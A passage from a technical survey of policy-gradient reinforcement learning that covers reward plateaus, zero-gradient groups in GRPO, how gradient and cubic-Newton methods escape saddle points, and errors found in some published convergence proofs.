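‖∇J‖ ≤ 6 · N · g · s^(2/3)

where N is the length of the answer, g bounds how strongly the parameters affect the token scores, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. The average reward does not appear, so the gradient can vanish at a bad policy as easily as at a good one. The exponent makes the bound fairly loose: reducing s by a factor of 1,000 reduces it only by a factor of 100.

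The same researchers ran experiments on small classification tasks to separate the effects of a flat objective from those of poor sampling. The tasks were small enough that they could compute exact gradients by checking the reward of every label. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per input. They then rewarded only one label per input, and for some inputs this was not a label the model had learned. On these inputs, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with exact gradients, while supervised training on the rewarded labels quickly reached the maximum.

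In the one-choice task, supervised training escapes the nearly flat region of σ(θ) around θ = −10 because it maximises log σ(θ) instead. The slope of log σ(θ) at θ = −10 is almost exactly 1, so about 11 updates with a step size of 1 are enough to reach θ = 0.

On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the default reinforcement learning run reached a training reward of 0.101. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses all lowered the reward, while supervised training beforehand raised it to 0.537. A higher learning rate magnifies the updates from all prompts, so those with near-zero gradients still contribute almost nothing. A shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the steps, still allowed later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after the full phase.

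*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to higher derivatives. If the reward variance is low across the training prompts, the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly. The time needed for a fixed improvement has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power −⅓, so a variance 1,000 times lower raises the bound tenfold.

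They tested the link by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, all scaled to the same range. One of these ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.111. The ordinary reward models had variances from 0.314 to 0.630. Training with the perfectly accurate model improved the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Across the reward signals tested, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the training reward after one pass through the data, and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. (The "true" reward was itself a high-quality reward model that stood in for human judgement.)

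These papers also describe limits of the earlier remedies. The 2025 paper calls the natural gradient impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. PPO is a popular policy gradient algorithm related to the natural gradient, and Li and colleagues cite the natural gradient's speed to explain PPO's success. But the 2023 paper proves that PPO's gradient equals the plain policy gradient at the start of each iteration, so it vanishes in the same way.

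### Zero estimates and zero gradients

Many language models learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all rewards in the group are equal, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the gradient estimate is then exactly zero, leaving only the penalty for moving away from a reference model, if the algorithm includes that penalty.

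If rewards are right-or-wrong and each answer succeeds independently with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same reward, and so give no update, with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G (*Goldilocks RL*, 2026). For p = 0.001 and G = 8, about 99% of groups contain only failures. Below p ≈ 0.083, more than half of all groups of eight give no update. In the experiments of *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point of training.

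The true gradient can be nonzero even when the estimate is zero. Without the division by the standard deviation, the estimate from a group of eight averages ⅞ of the true gradient, so the rare groups with a success make up for the many zeros.

| Policy | Return | True gradient norm | Groups of eight with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching task, two fair coins | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8% |
| One choice, p = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 99.2% |
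| One choice, p = 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 99.2% |
| Twenty choices, each p = ¼ | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹² | all but about 7 in a trillion |

Sampling noise can move a policy off a saddle far more easily than off a plateau. The true gradient is zero at the saddle, but almost every group contains both successes and failures and produces a nonzero estimate. On the plateaus, almost every estimate is zero even though the true gradient is positive.

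Larger groups improve the gradient estimate. At p = 0.001, a group of 693 answers contains a success about half the time. But larger groups do not make the true slope steeper. Even with exact gradients, the one-choice policy needs about 1,000 updates of step size 1 to get from p = 0.001 to ½.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training on 190 mathematics problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model dominated the updates. But 512 failures do not prove that the model cannot solve a problem. If its chance of success were 0.001 per attempt, it would still fail all 512 about 60% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accordingly treats zero observed successes as a sign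 of low success probability.

Differing rewards do not guarantee a useful gradient either. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified transformer that must apply a sequence of L operations to a starting state and earns a reward only for the correct final state. The model can already perform each operation but has not learned which one to apply next. Beyond a critical length, the initial policy is right about once in d attempts, where d is the number of possible states, and the true gradient is exponentially small in L. The model earns its rewards mostly through lucky guesses, which provide almost no information about the correct steps.

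### Getting off the plateau

The simplest response to equal-reward groups is to discard them and train on the rest, as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the model must still generate the discarded answers, and proposes predicting each prompt's difficulty beforehand. Both approaches reserve updates for prompts of intermediate difficulty, but neither increases an unsolved prompt's own gradient.

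Other methods create a signal where the reward gives none. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) ranks wrong answers using a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with correctness. The resulting update no longer estimates ∇J, so its usefulness depends on how well the substitute signal tracks real progress. *EP-GRPO* (2026) calls it an open challenge to find a principled signal that needs no external computation.

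Including easier problems in training can help a policy leave a plateau without changing the reward. Huang and colleagues proved that when problem lengths in the training set increase in small steps, progress on shorter problems makes slightly longer ones learnable before the gradient disappears. With large gaps between lengths, the return on the next length stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Their experiments on multiplying numbers of different lengths showed the same contrast, and some plateaus persisted when the gaps were large. In their theory, supervised training on the intermediate steps also gets past the critical length.

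A long flat stretch in a training curve can therefore precede rapid improvement. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), which studies models that can decline to answer and that lose points for errors, describes its plateau as "a slow manifold, not a trap". The time to escape varied by more than five orders of magnitude over a narrow range of one setting, so the plateau could end quickly or outlast any realistic training budget.

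## How do gradient methods get away from saddle points?

A strict saddle is easier to leave than a plateau because any displacement along a direction of upward curvature grows by a roughly constant factor at every update. A run therefore escapes quickly once it has moved slightly in such a direction. Policy gradient proofs rely on sampling noise in the gradient estimates to cause this first move, and they need conditions guaranteeing that the noise has a component along one of these directions.

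### Exact gradients

Near a strict saddle θ*, the gradient of J is approximately H(θ − θ*), where H is the Hessian at θ*. A gradient ascent step of size α therefore multiplies the displacement from θ* along each eigenvector of H by about 1 + αλ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. If α is below 1/L, with L the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, the displacement shrinks along eigenvectors in whose direction J curves downward and grows exponentially along those in whose direction it curves upward.

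At the saddle of the matching task, λ = 1/8 in the direction (1, 1). With a step size of 1, a displacement in that direction grows by a factor of 1.125 per update. Growing from 0.01 to 1 takes about 39 updates, and growing from 0.000001 to 1 takes about 117. Each tenfold reduction in the initial displacement adds only about 20 updates. But on the line b = −a, the displacement in that direction is exactly zero, so it stays at zero.

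Much of the answer comes from general optimisation research that was later applied to policies. In *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved that exact gradient descent rarely converges to a strict saddle of a twice-differentiable objective. If the step size is below 1/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, the starting points that lead to a given strict saddle have zero volume. Near the saddle, these points lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like the line b = −a in the plane. The small step size makes each update invertible, so the starting points that reach this surface after many updates also have zero volume.

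This result does not limit how long the escape takes. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Jin and colleagues, 2017) constructs objectives on which a randomly started run passes a series of saddles and needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The delay builds up because, as the run leaves one saddle, it moves closer to the unlucky surface of the next.

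To see how fast this compounds, suppose the displacement needed at the next saddle halves at every update until the run reaches that saddle, then grows by a factor of 1.125 per update. If the first escape takes 39 updates, the displacement for the second shrinks by a factor of 2³⁹, so the second escape takes about 230 updates. The third takes about 1,350 and the fourth about 8,000.

### Added noise

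A small random displacement at each saddle prevents this build-up. With a displacement of even 0.000001 in the escape direction, the escape takes about 117 updates, no matter how many saddles came before.

In *Escaping from Saddle Points*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) added random noise to every stochastic gradient step and proved that, if all saddles are strict, the number of steps needed to get near a local optimum grows only polynomially. In 2017, Jin and colleagues showed that with exact gradients it is enough to add a random displacement when the gradient is small. Their method reaches an ε-SOSP in order 1/ε² updates, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the same order the ascent argument needs just to find a small gradient.

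The number of parameters has little effect on how many updates it takes to escape a saddle point. A random displacement of length 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions typically has a component of only about 0.001 along any one direction. If the component along the escape direction grows by a factor of 1.125 per update, it reaches size 1 after about 59 updates. The chance that this component starts more than a hundred times smaller than 0.001 is slightly under 1%, and starting exactly a hundred times smaller adds only 39 updates.

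Adding noise is less attractive in reinforcement learning, where the gradient estimates are already noisy. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier policy-search method that added random perturbations, and warn that this can increase the variance. They instead use the noise that sampling already produces. That noise may be stronger in some directions than in others, and may have no component in the direction of escape.

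### The noise condition

Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018), in *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, stated what the sampling noise must do. Let v be the unit eigenvector for λmax and g the gradient estimate. The noise condition requires a constant η > 0 such that, at every θ,

E[(v·g)²] ≥ η

This is called the correlated negative curvature condition. At a saddle, g averages to zero, so the left-hand side is the variance of g along v.

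The size of η has only a weak effect on the escape time. If x is the displacement along v, each update replaces x by (1 + αλ)x plus α times the noise. For a run that starts exactly at the saddle, the variance of x after k updates is about

(αη/2λ) · ((1 + αλ)^(2k) − 1)

With λ = 1/8, α = 0.01 and η = ¼, the standard deviation of x reaches 1 after about 1,850 updates. It takes about 3,700 updates if the noise variance is one hundredth as large, and the run never escapes if there is no noise along v.

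Noise can also lower the expected return at first, because random movement in directions where J curves downward can lose more than movement along v gains. Proofs must therefore cover enough updates, on the order of 1/(αλ), for exponential growth along v to outweigh these losses.

The original proof by Daneshmand and colleagues contained an error that invalidated their stated rate. Zhang and colleagues report that they found the error, told the authors and suggested a fix, and that the authors then corrected the proof using a similar idea.

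### How a reward offset can stop an escape

Adding the same constant C to the total reward of every run raises J by C everywhere, so the gradient and Hessian of J stay the same. Like a baseline, the constant changes the noise in the REINFORCE gradient estimate but not its average.

At the saddle of the matching task, each choice sets its own component of the summed log-probability gradients to +½ if it is option 1 and −½ if it is option 2. If the choices agree, the sum is (½, ½) or (−½, −½), which lies along the escape direction (1, 1). If they differ, the sum lies along (1, −1), where J curves downward. The reward for agreement therefore determines all the noise along the escape direction.

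With rewards of 1 and 0, half of the runs agree, and their estimates have a squared component of ½ along the unit vector in the direction (1, 1). The second moment is therefore ¼. The table gives the same calculation for other rewards and estimators. The true gradient is zero in every row.

| Rewards for agreeing and differing | Estimator | Second moment along (1, 1) | Second moment along (1, −1) |
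|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | REINFORCE | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | REINFORCE | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0 and −1 | REINFORCE | 0 | 1/4 |
| −1 and −2 | REINFORCE | 1/4 | 1 |
| 0 and −1 | REINFORCE, baseline −½ | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| 0 and −1 | exact critic | 1/32 | 5/32 |

With rewards of 0 and −1 and no baseline, a training run that starts at a = b = 0 never escapes, because it stays on the line b = −a, where the choices agree at most half the time. Episodes in which the choices agree have reward 0, so they do not change the parameters. When the choices differ, a and b move by equal and opposite amounts. On this line q = 1 − p, so if the first choice is option 1 and the second is option 2, the gradients of the log-probabilities are 1 − p for a and −(1 − p) for b. In the opposite case they are −p and p. Both updates keep the parameters on the line.

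Averaging many runs per update doesn't help, because every estimate points along the same line. The trap can arise from an ordinary starting point, since setting all of a softmax policy's parameters to zero is a natural way to give every action the same initial probability.

With rewards of 1 and 0, only runs that agree change the parameters. If the parameters start at zero, every update keeps them on the line b = a, where the return approaches 1 at both ends. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the best policies, gradient or Hessian, but it determines whether REINFORCE can leave the coin-tossing policy.

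A baseline of −½, the average return at the saddle, restores the missing noise. Replacing the total reward with exact Q-values also restores it, because the gradient term for the first choice is then multiplied by that choice's average outcome instead of the outcome of that run. A badly chosen baseline can remove the noise. For example, subtracting 1 from rewards of 1 and 0 recreates the version that cannot escape.

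A larger offset adds more noise along (1, 1) but makes ordinary gradient estimation harder. The single decision between rewards of 11 and 10 needed 441 runs to reduce the standard error to the size of the slope, compared with one run for rewards of 1 and 0.

### Random horizons and enlarged steps

Zhang and colleagues proved that a modified policy gradient method reaches an ε-SOSP with high probability. They first constructed a gradient estimate that is unbiased for the infinite-horizon return even though every run is finite:

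1. Follow the policy, stopping with probability 1 − γ at each step. The last state and action are then distributed like the policy's discounted visits.
2. Continue from there, now stopping with probability 1 − √γ at each step, and add up the rewards with a weight of γ^(t/2) on the reward t steps ahead.
3. Multiply this total by the gradient of the log-probability of the action from the first stage, and divide by 1 − γ.

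The second stage includes a reward t steps ahead with probability γ^(t/2) and weights it by γ^(t/2), so its average weight is γᵗ, the correct discount. An earlier technique, which stops with probability 1 − γ at each step and uses no weights, is also unbiased, but an unusually long run can produce an arbitrarily large total. With the weights, the total cannot exceed Rmax/(1 − √γ), about 200·Rmax for γ = 0.99, and the proof that the method escapes saddle points requires such a bound.

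The algorithm uses a small step size α for most updates and a larger one, β, at regular intervals. The large step amplifies the noise along the escape direction, and the small steps that follow let the displacement grow. The theorem requires the following orders of magnitude. The last column sets every constant to 1 and ignores logarithms.

| Quantity | Order | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Large step size β | ε² | 10⁻⁴ |
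| Small step size α | ε^4.5 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Updates per cycle (one large step and the small steps after it) | ε⁻⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| Guaranteed gain per cycle away from an ε-SOSP | ε⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Total updates | ε⁻⁹ | 10¹⁸ |

The last row follows from the two rows above it. J can rise only by a bounded amount, so at most order ε⁻⁴ cycles can achieve the guaranteed gain, and each cycle lasts order ε⁻⁵ updates.

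The failure probability δ comes from the same calculation. If a cycle starts at an ε-SOSP, noise may reduce J, but the step sizes keep the expected loss below about δ/2 times the guaranteed gain. If more than a fraction δ of the cycles in a long enough run started elsewhere, the gains would exceed the losses by more than J can rise in total. A cycle's starting point chosen at random from such a run is therefore an ε-SOSP with probability at least 1 − δ.

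### Why the rewards must have one sign

Zhang and colleagues derive the noise condition from two assumptions about the task and the policy. All rewards must have the same sign and an absolute value of at least some r > 0, and all eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix must be above some m > 0.

The argument is easiest to see for REINFORCE. Let S be the sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities in a run. If the total reward R(τ) always has an absolute value of at least r, then

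E[(v·g)²] = E[R(τ)²(v·S)²] ≥ r² · E[(v·S)²] ≥ r²m

The last step holds because the terms of S from different time steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to at least vᵀFv. The Fisher condition ensures that random actions produce variation in every direction, and the condition on rewards prevents a zero reward from cancelling it.

In the matching task, rewards of 0 and −1 violate the reward condition, and the noise condition fails. Rewards of 1 and 0 also violate the reward condition, but the noise condition holds at the saddle, so one-signed rewards are sufficient but not necessary for the noise condition. With rewards of −1 and −2, r = 1 and m = ¼ at the saddle, and the lower bound of ¼ equals the actual second moment.

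A baseline could reintroduce the problem by cancelling the reward, but Zhang and colleagues prove that their own estimators with baselines still meet the condition because the horizons are random. Suppose every reward is exactly 1 and γ = 0.99. The true value of every action is 100, but the second-stage estimate has a standard deviation of about 57 because the stopping time is random. The baseline uses a separate stopping time, so subtracting it does not remove this noise. If the baseline and the Q-value were both exact, there would be no such variation.

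The bound on the number of updates is proportional to 1/η, and η is proportional to r², so reducing the smallest reward from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by at least 100 if the other constants stay the same. The simple calculation above suggests that real escape times depend much more weakly on the noise.

The assumptions must also hold at every θ, and few policies meet this requirement. Zhang and colleagues point out that Gaussian policies have bounded log-probability gradients if the parameters, features and actions are bounded, but their algorithm does nothing to keep the parameters bounded. For logistic choices, the Fisher matrix approaches zero as the choices become certain. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the matching task, even when all rewards have the same sign, although its assumptions hold in any bounded region around the saddle.

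### When an offset changes the task

Zhang and colleagues argue that adding a suitable constant to every reward satisfies the reward condition, and they shifted the rewards in a pendulum experiment by −0.5 to do this. They prove that such an offset leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in discounted tasks that continue forever, where a constant C adds C/(1 − γ) to every policy's return. The same holds when every run has the same fixed length, because every policy then receives the same total offset.

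Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts. A positive constant favours long episodes, and a negative one favours short ones. Suppose that at every step the agent can finish, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or wait, which earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the best policy finishes at once and has a return of 1. If we add C to every reward, finishing at once has a return of 1 + C and waiting forever has a return of 10C, so the best policy never finishes when C is above 1/9.

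A negative offset can do the reverse. If an agent earns 1 for every step that it keeps a pole upright, and the episode ends when the pole falls, subtracting 2 from every reward makes the reward for each step −1. The best policy is then to drop the pole as soon as possible.

The result holds again if the offset continues after the episode ends, which is equivalent to adding γC/(1 − γ) to the episode's final reward. With C = 0.5 in the waiting task, finishing at once then earns 1 + 0.5 + 4.5 = 6, compared with 5 for waiting forever. The difference is 1, as it was without the offset. Without this correction, if a training program stops counting rewards when the episode ends, an offset added to help the policy escape saddles may change which policy is best.

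### A proof for ordinary REINFORCE

Yang and colleagues analysed REINFORCE with a constant step size of order ε², without enlarged steps. They assumed positive rewards, a positive definite Fisher matrix and a version of the quantitative strict-saddle condition on J, with thresholds of ε for the gradient norm and √(ρε) for the upward curvature. J must also be strongly concave around each local maximum. This condition rules out plateaus as well as the matching task.

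Their proof divides the parameter space into three regions:

- Where the gradient norm is at least ε, one update raises the expected return by at least ½αε².
- Near a saddle, a limited number of updates raises it by at least α²η√(ρε), with η from the noise condition.
- Close enough to a local maximum, the parameters stay nearby for about (1/α²)·log(1/δ) updates with high probability.

Since J is bounded, the gains in the first two regions cannot continue forever. A run must eventually get near a local maximum, where it stays long enough for the algorithm to return a good point. Yang and colleagues conclude that if α is of order ε², then order ε⁻⁴·⁵ updates are sufficient, with one trajectory per update. That would be a large improvement on ε⁻⁹.

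However, two steps in the proof appear to be wrong. The first is the lower bound on the gain near a saddle. This should depend on (E[v·g])², the squared component of the true gradient along v, but the proof uses E[(v·g)²], the second moment of the estimate along v, which can be much larger. At the matching-task saddle with rewards of 1 and 0, the true gradient is zero but the second moment is ¼, so the proof includes a gain of at least α/4 from a term that is zero.

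The second error is in the total, because the proof bounds the gain from a whole visit to a saddle region and then uses that bound as if it applied to each update of the visit. Yang and colleagues give the length of a visit as order ε⁻⁰·⁵, but their formula also contains the step size α. With α of order ε², the formula gives a length of order ε⁻¹·⁵. Even if the gain per visit were right, counting the updates correctly would raise the total from ε⁻⁴·⁵ to ε⁻⁶.

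The published argument does not establish the rate of ε⁻⁴·⁵ for REINFORCE. The rate could still be right, since Jin and colleagues proved a bound of order ε⁻⁴, up to logarithmic factors, for general stochastic gradient descent in 2019, which Mu and Klabjan cite.

The example that is meant to show that a policy problem can satisfy the condition on J also fails. Yang and colleagues describe a task with three states in which, outside a small square of parameters, the probability of going left is

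e^(‖θ‖²/2 − 1)/√(2π)

They call the resulting J strongly concave there, but this function is convex and grows without limit. At ‖θ‖ = 2 it is about 1.08, too large for a probability. Other tasks may satisfy the condition, but this example does not show that any do.

### Truncated runs

The estimator of Zhang and colleagues requires specially drawn random horizons. Mu and Klabjan proved that a policy gradient method that stops every run after a fixed number of steps H can still reach an ε-SOSP if H is large enough, despite the truncation bias.

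The bias must be at most a constant multiple of the step size, which is of order ε². Discounting shrinks the ignored rewards exponentially with the horizon H, so a horizon proportional to log(1/ε²) is enough. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, γᴴ falls to ε² at H ≈ 916, though constants in the bound may require a somewhat longer horizon.

To analyse a saddle, Mu and Klabjan compare the real run with an imaginary one on the second-order Taylor approximation of J, using the same noise in both. The imaginary run is easy to follow because its displacement along each eigenvector grows or shrinks at a fixed rate. They show that the two runs stay close for long enough that the real run also gains. The number of updates allowed for an escape is

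log(1 + 2dσ²/s²) / log(1 + 2αω)

where d is the number of parameters, σ bounds the length of a gradient estimate, s² is the smallest noise variance along any direction of upward curvature, and ω is the curvature tolerance. As in the simple calculation for the matching task, the strength of the noise appears only inside a logarithm.

With α of order ε² and ω of order √ε, an escape takes order ε⁻²·⁵ updates. Dividing this by α² gives a bound on the whole run of order ε⁻⁶·⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, the bound is 10¹³ updates.

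Mu and Klabjan assume the noise condition rather than deriving it from properties of the rewards or the policy. Their version requires noise along every direction of upward curvature, but only near strict saddles. It also requires the noise covariance to change gradually with θ. The matching task with rewards of 0 and −1 violates the noise assumption at its saddle. Mu and Klabjan's estimator credits each action only with later rewards, but the only reward in this task comes at the end, so it gives the same updates as REINFORCE.

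Adding equal random noise in all directions would satisfy the condition. In the matching task with rewards of 0 and −1, adding noise with variance 0.0025 to each component of the gradient estimate would be enough to escape the saddle point in roughly 3,700 updates at α = 0.01. Rewards of 1 and 0 produce a hundred times that variance without any added noise.

### Learned critics

Mu and Klabjan were also the first to prove that an actor-critic method reaches approximate second-order stationary points. Their critic estimates Q(s, a) as a weighted sum of given features. Before every policy update, it adjusts the weights by temporal-difference learning. After each step, it moves its estimate for the current state and action towards the reward just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state and action. The method then uses the average of the weights to estimate the policy gradient.

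The proof requires the gradient bias from the critic's error to be of order α. More precisely, the average fourth power of the error must be of order α⁴. That average is roughly inversely proportional to the number of critic steps, so each policy update needs about 1/α⁴ critic steps, or order ε⁻⁸. The number of policy updates is still of order ε⁻⁶·⁵, so the total number of critic steps is of order ε⁻¹⁴·⁵.

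Each policy update also changes how often the agent visits each state. Earlier analyses of temporal-difference learning assumed that these frequencies had already settled to their long-run values, which is unrealistic just after an update. Mu and Klabjan removed this assumption. Removing it adds an error term of order 1/K, where K is the number of critic steps. This is small compared with the existing term, which is roughly of order 1/√K.

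The proof still assumes that the features can represent the Q-function of every policy exactly. A version of the matching task shows what can go wrong without this assumption. Suppose the critic's features encode the current step and the option the agent has just picked, but not its earlier pick. For the second choice, the critic learns an average reward of p for option 1 and 1 − p for option 2, which gives the correct slope for b. For the first choice, it learns from its own estimates for the second choice. These do not depend on what the agent picked first, so the critic gives both options the same value, and the average update to a is zero.

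From a = 1 and b = 0, the average updates leave a unchanged and increase b without limit. The probability of picking option 1 second approaches 1, while the probability of picking it first stays at 0.731. The return approaches 0.731, and the average update approaches zero. But the true slope with respect to a approaches 0.197, far above the tolerance of ε = 0.01 for a first-order stationary point. Extra critic steps would not correct this, because the critic has already learned the best values this method can find with those features. Mu and Klabjan leave critics with such permanent errors to future work.

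## How do methods that use curvature find second-order stationary points?

Whereas a gradient method needs noise to push it off a saddle, an algorithm that estimates the Hessian can compute a direction of upward curvature and step along it, even where the gradient is zero. Its convergence proof therefore does not require a noise condition, a lower bound on the Fisher matrix, or rewards that all have the same sign. However, the algorithm must estimate second derivatives from trajectories and solve an auxiliary optimisation problem at every update.

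### The Hessian as an average over trajectories

The policy gradient is the average of R(τ)∇log pθ(τ), where R(τ) is the total discounted reward of a trajectory and pθ(τ) is its probability. Differentiating again produces two terms, because θ appears both in ∇log pθ(τ) and in the probabilities that weight the average. The first term contains the second derivatives ∇²log pθ(τ). The second contains another factor of ∇log pθ(τ), by the same identity that produced the policy gradient:

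H(θ) = E[ R(τ) · ( ∇²log pθ(τ) + ∇log pθ(τ) ∇log pθ(τ)ᵀ ) ]

The last product is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th first derivatives. The environment's unknown probabilities drop out again, so an agent can estimate H from its own runs. As with the gradient, adding a constant to every run's reward does not change the average of the estimate.

At the saddle of the matching task, the log-probability of each choice has a second derivative of −¼ whichever option the agent picks, and a first derivative of +½ or −½. When the choices agree, the first derivatives have the same sign, so every entry of the product matrix is ¼. Adding −¼ on the diagonal leaves a matrix with 0 on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere. Runs in which the choices differ have zero reward, so they add nothing to the average. The choices agree in half of the runs, so the average is the exact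 Hessian, with 0 on the diagonal and 1/8 elsewhere.

With rewards of 0 and −1, only the runs that differ contribute, and each gives the same matrix as before. The Hessian estimate still shows the upward curvature along (1, 1), even though REINFORCE without a baseline could not leave the line b = −a with these rewards. But a large offset adds noise. With rewards of 11 and 10, the standard deviation of the off-diagonal entry is 21 times its mean, the same ratio as for the gradient in the single decision between those rewards.

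Better estimators use the order of events. Suppose a run has two actions with log-probability gradients u₀ and u₁ and rewards r₀ and r₁, ignoring discounts. The second action cannot affect r₀, so the terms that combine r₀ with the second action's derivatives average to zero and only add noise. The estimator of Shen, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hessian Aided Policy Gradient*, omits some of these terms but keeps r₀u₀u₁ᵀ. Sun and colleagues remove that one too by giving each reward only the derivatives of the actions up to that point:

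H(θ) = E[ Σₖ γᵏrₖ · ( ∇²Xₖ + ∇Xₖ ∇Xₖᵀ ) ], where Xₖ is the sum of log πθ(aᵢ | sᵢ) for i ≤ k

This change limits the size of the estimate regardless of the run's length. With γ = 0.99 and all reward and smoothness constants set to 1, the bound for the older estimator grows by about 10,000 with each step and reaches 5 million at 500 steps. The bound for the new estimator is about 2 million at any length, which is smaller for runs longer than about 200 steps. The new estimate is also symmetric for every run, as a Hessian should be, while the older one is symmetric only on average because it contains the term r₀u₀u₁ᵀ.

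Another form of the Hessian, which *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) attributes to Kakade, uses the action values Qθ(s, a) instead of the rewards of a run:

H(θ) = Σₛ dθ(s) Σₐ πθ(a | s) [ Q(∇²log π + ∇log π ∇log πᵀ) + ∇log π ∇Qᵀ + ∇Q ∇log πᵀ ]

The gradient ∇Q is hard to estimate because it measures how the value of an action changes when the agent's later behaviour changes. *Second-Order Actor-Critic Methods for Discounted MDPs via Policy Hessian Decomposition* (2026) treats Q as locally constant, which sets ∇Q to zero. It justifies this by having the critic learn much faster than the policy. At the matching-task saddle, this approximation removes all the curvature. The terms with Q are zero there, since ¼ − ¼ = 0, and the Hessian's entries of 1/8 come entirely from ∇Q. A more accurate critic would not restore these entries, because they depend on how Q changes and not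 on its current value.

### Hessian-vector products

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, which would fill about four terabytes at four bytes each. The algorithms below can avoid storing it because they need only its product with one vector v at a time. For a single run, the product is

R(τ) · [ (∇log pθ(τ)·v) ∇log pθ(τ) + ∇²log pθ(τ) v ]

The first part takes only a dot product and a rescaling of a known vector. For the second part, Shen and colleagues suggest either Pearlmutter's 1994 algorithm, which computes the exact derivative of a gradient along v, or a finite difference. The finite difference evaluates the gradient of the log-probability at θ + cv and θ − cv for a small c, subtracts the second from the first and divides by 2c. Both evaluations use the recorded run, so they need no new data. With either method, time and memory grow in proportion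 to the number of parameters, as they do for an ordinary policy gradient. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) also uses the finite difference.

### Why plain Newton steps can lead to a saddle

Newton's method approximates J near θ by its second-order Taylor expansion and moves to the stationary point of that expansion, a displacement of −H⁻¹∇J. This point is the expansion's maximum if H has only negative eigenvalues, but a saddle or a minimum if H has a positive eigenvalue, and the method moves to it in either case.

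Suppose an agent in the matching task starts at a = b = 0.5, where J = 0.530 and the gradient points away from the saddle. The Hessian's eigenvalue along (1, 1) is 0.096, so dividing the gradient by this eigenvalue and reversing the sign gives a step that moves the agent back past the origin.

| Newton steps | a = b | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.530 |
| 1 | −0.097 | 0.501 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.500 |

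Gradient ascent from the same point would raise J towards 1, but Newton's method lowers J at each step and converges to the coin-tossing policy, where the Newton step is zero.

Maniyar, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Cubic-regularized Policy Newton Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* that estimating the Hessian from samples makes the problem worse, because the estimate may have eigenvalues of the wrong sign even where the true Hessian does not. An eigenvalue close to zero also produces a very large step, because Newton's method divides by it.

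### The cubic model

Nesterov and Polyak's cubic-regularised Newton method keeps the Taylor expansion but adds a penalty on long steps. For maximisation, each update moves by the displacement h that maximises

m(δ) = ∇J(θ)·δ + ½δᵀHδ − (M/6)‖δ‖³

The penalty grows faster than the quadratic term, so m always has a maximum, even if H has positive eigenvalues. If M is at least ρ, the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, then m(δ) never exceeds the true change in J. The step h therefore raises J by at least m(h).

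The maximiser satisfies two conditions:

- ∇J + Hh = (M/2)‖h‖h
- λmax(H) ≤ (M/2)‖h‖

The first condition sets the gradient of m to zero. The second holds because the penalty depends only on the length of the displacement, so h must maximise the quadratic part among all displacements of its length. If H had an eigenvalue above (M/2)‖h‖, another displacement of that length would give a larger value of m. The exact method stops only when h = 0, where the conditions become ∇J = 0 and λmax ≤ 0, so it can stop only at a second-order stationary point.

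The same conditions explain why a short step certifies an approximate one. Moving by h changes the Hessian by at most ρ‖h‖, and the gradient at the new point differs from ∇J + Hh by at most ½ρ‖h‖². So at θ + h

- the gradient norm is at most ½(M + ρ)‖h‖²
- the largest eigenvalue is at most (½M + ρ)‖h‖

With M = ρ, the gradient norm at θ + h is at most ρ‖h‖², and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there, λmax, is at most 1.5ρ‖h‖. If ‖h‖ is at most ⅔√(ε/ρ), the gradient norm is below ε and λmax is at most √(ρε), so θ + h is an ε-SOSP.

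Combining the two conditions gives m(h) ≥ (M/12)‖h‖³, so with M = ρ every step longer than ⅔√(ε/ρ) raises J by at least (2/81)·ε^(3/2)/√ρ. Since J is bounded, there are at most 40.5·√ρ·(J* − J(θ₀))/ε^(3/2) such steps. With ρ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and a total possible gain of 1, this limit is about 40 million steps. For gradient ascent, the ascent argument with L = 1 gives a limit of 200 million steps and guarantees only a small gradient.

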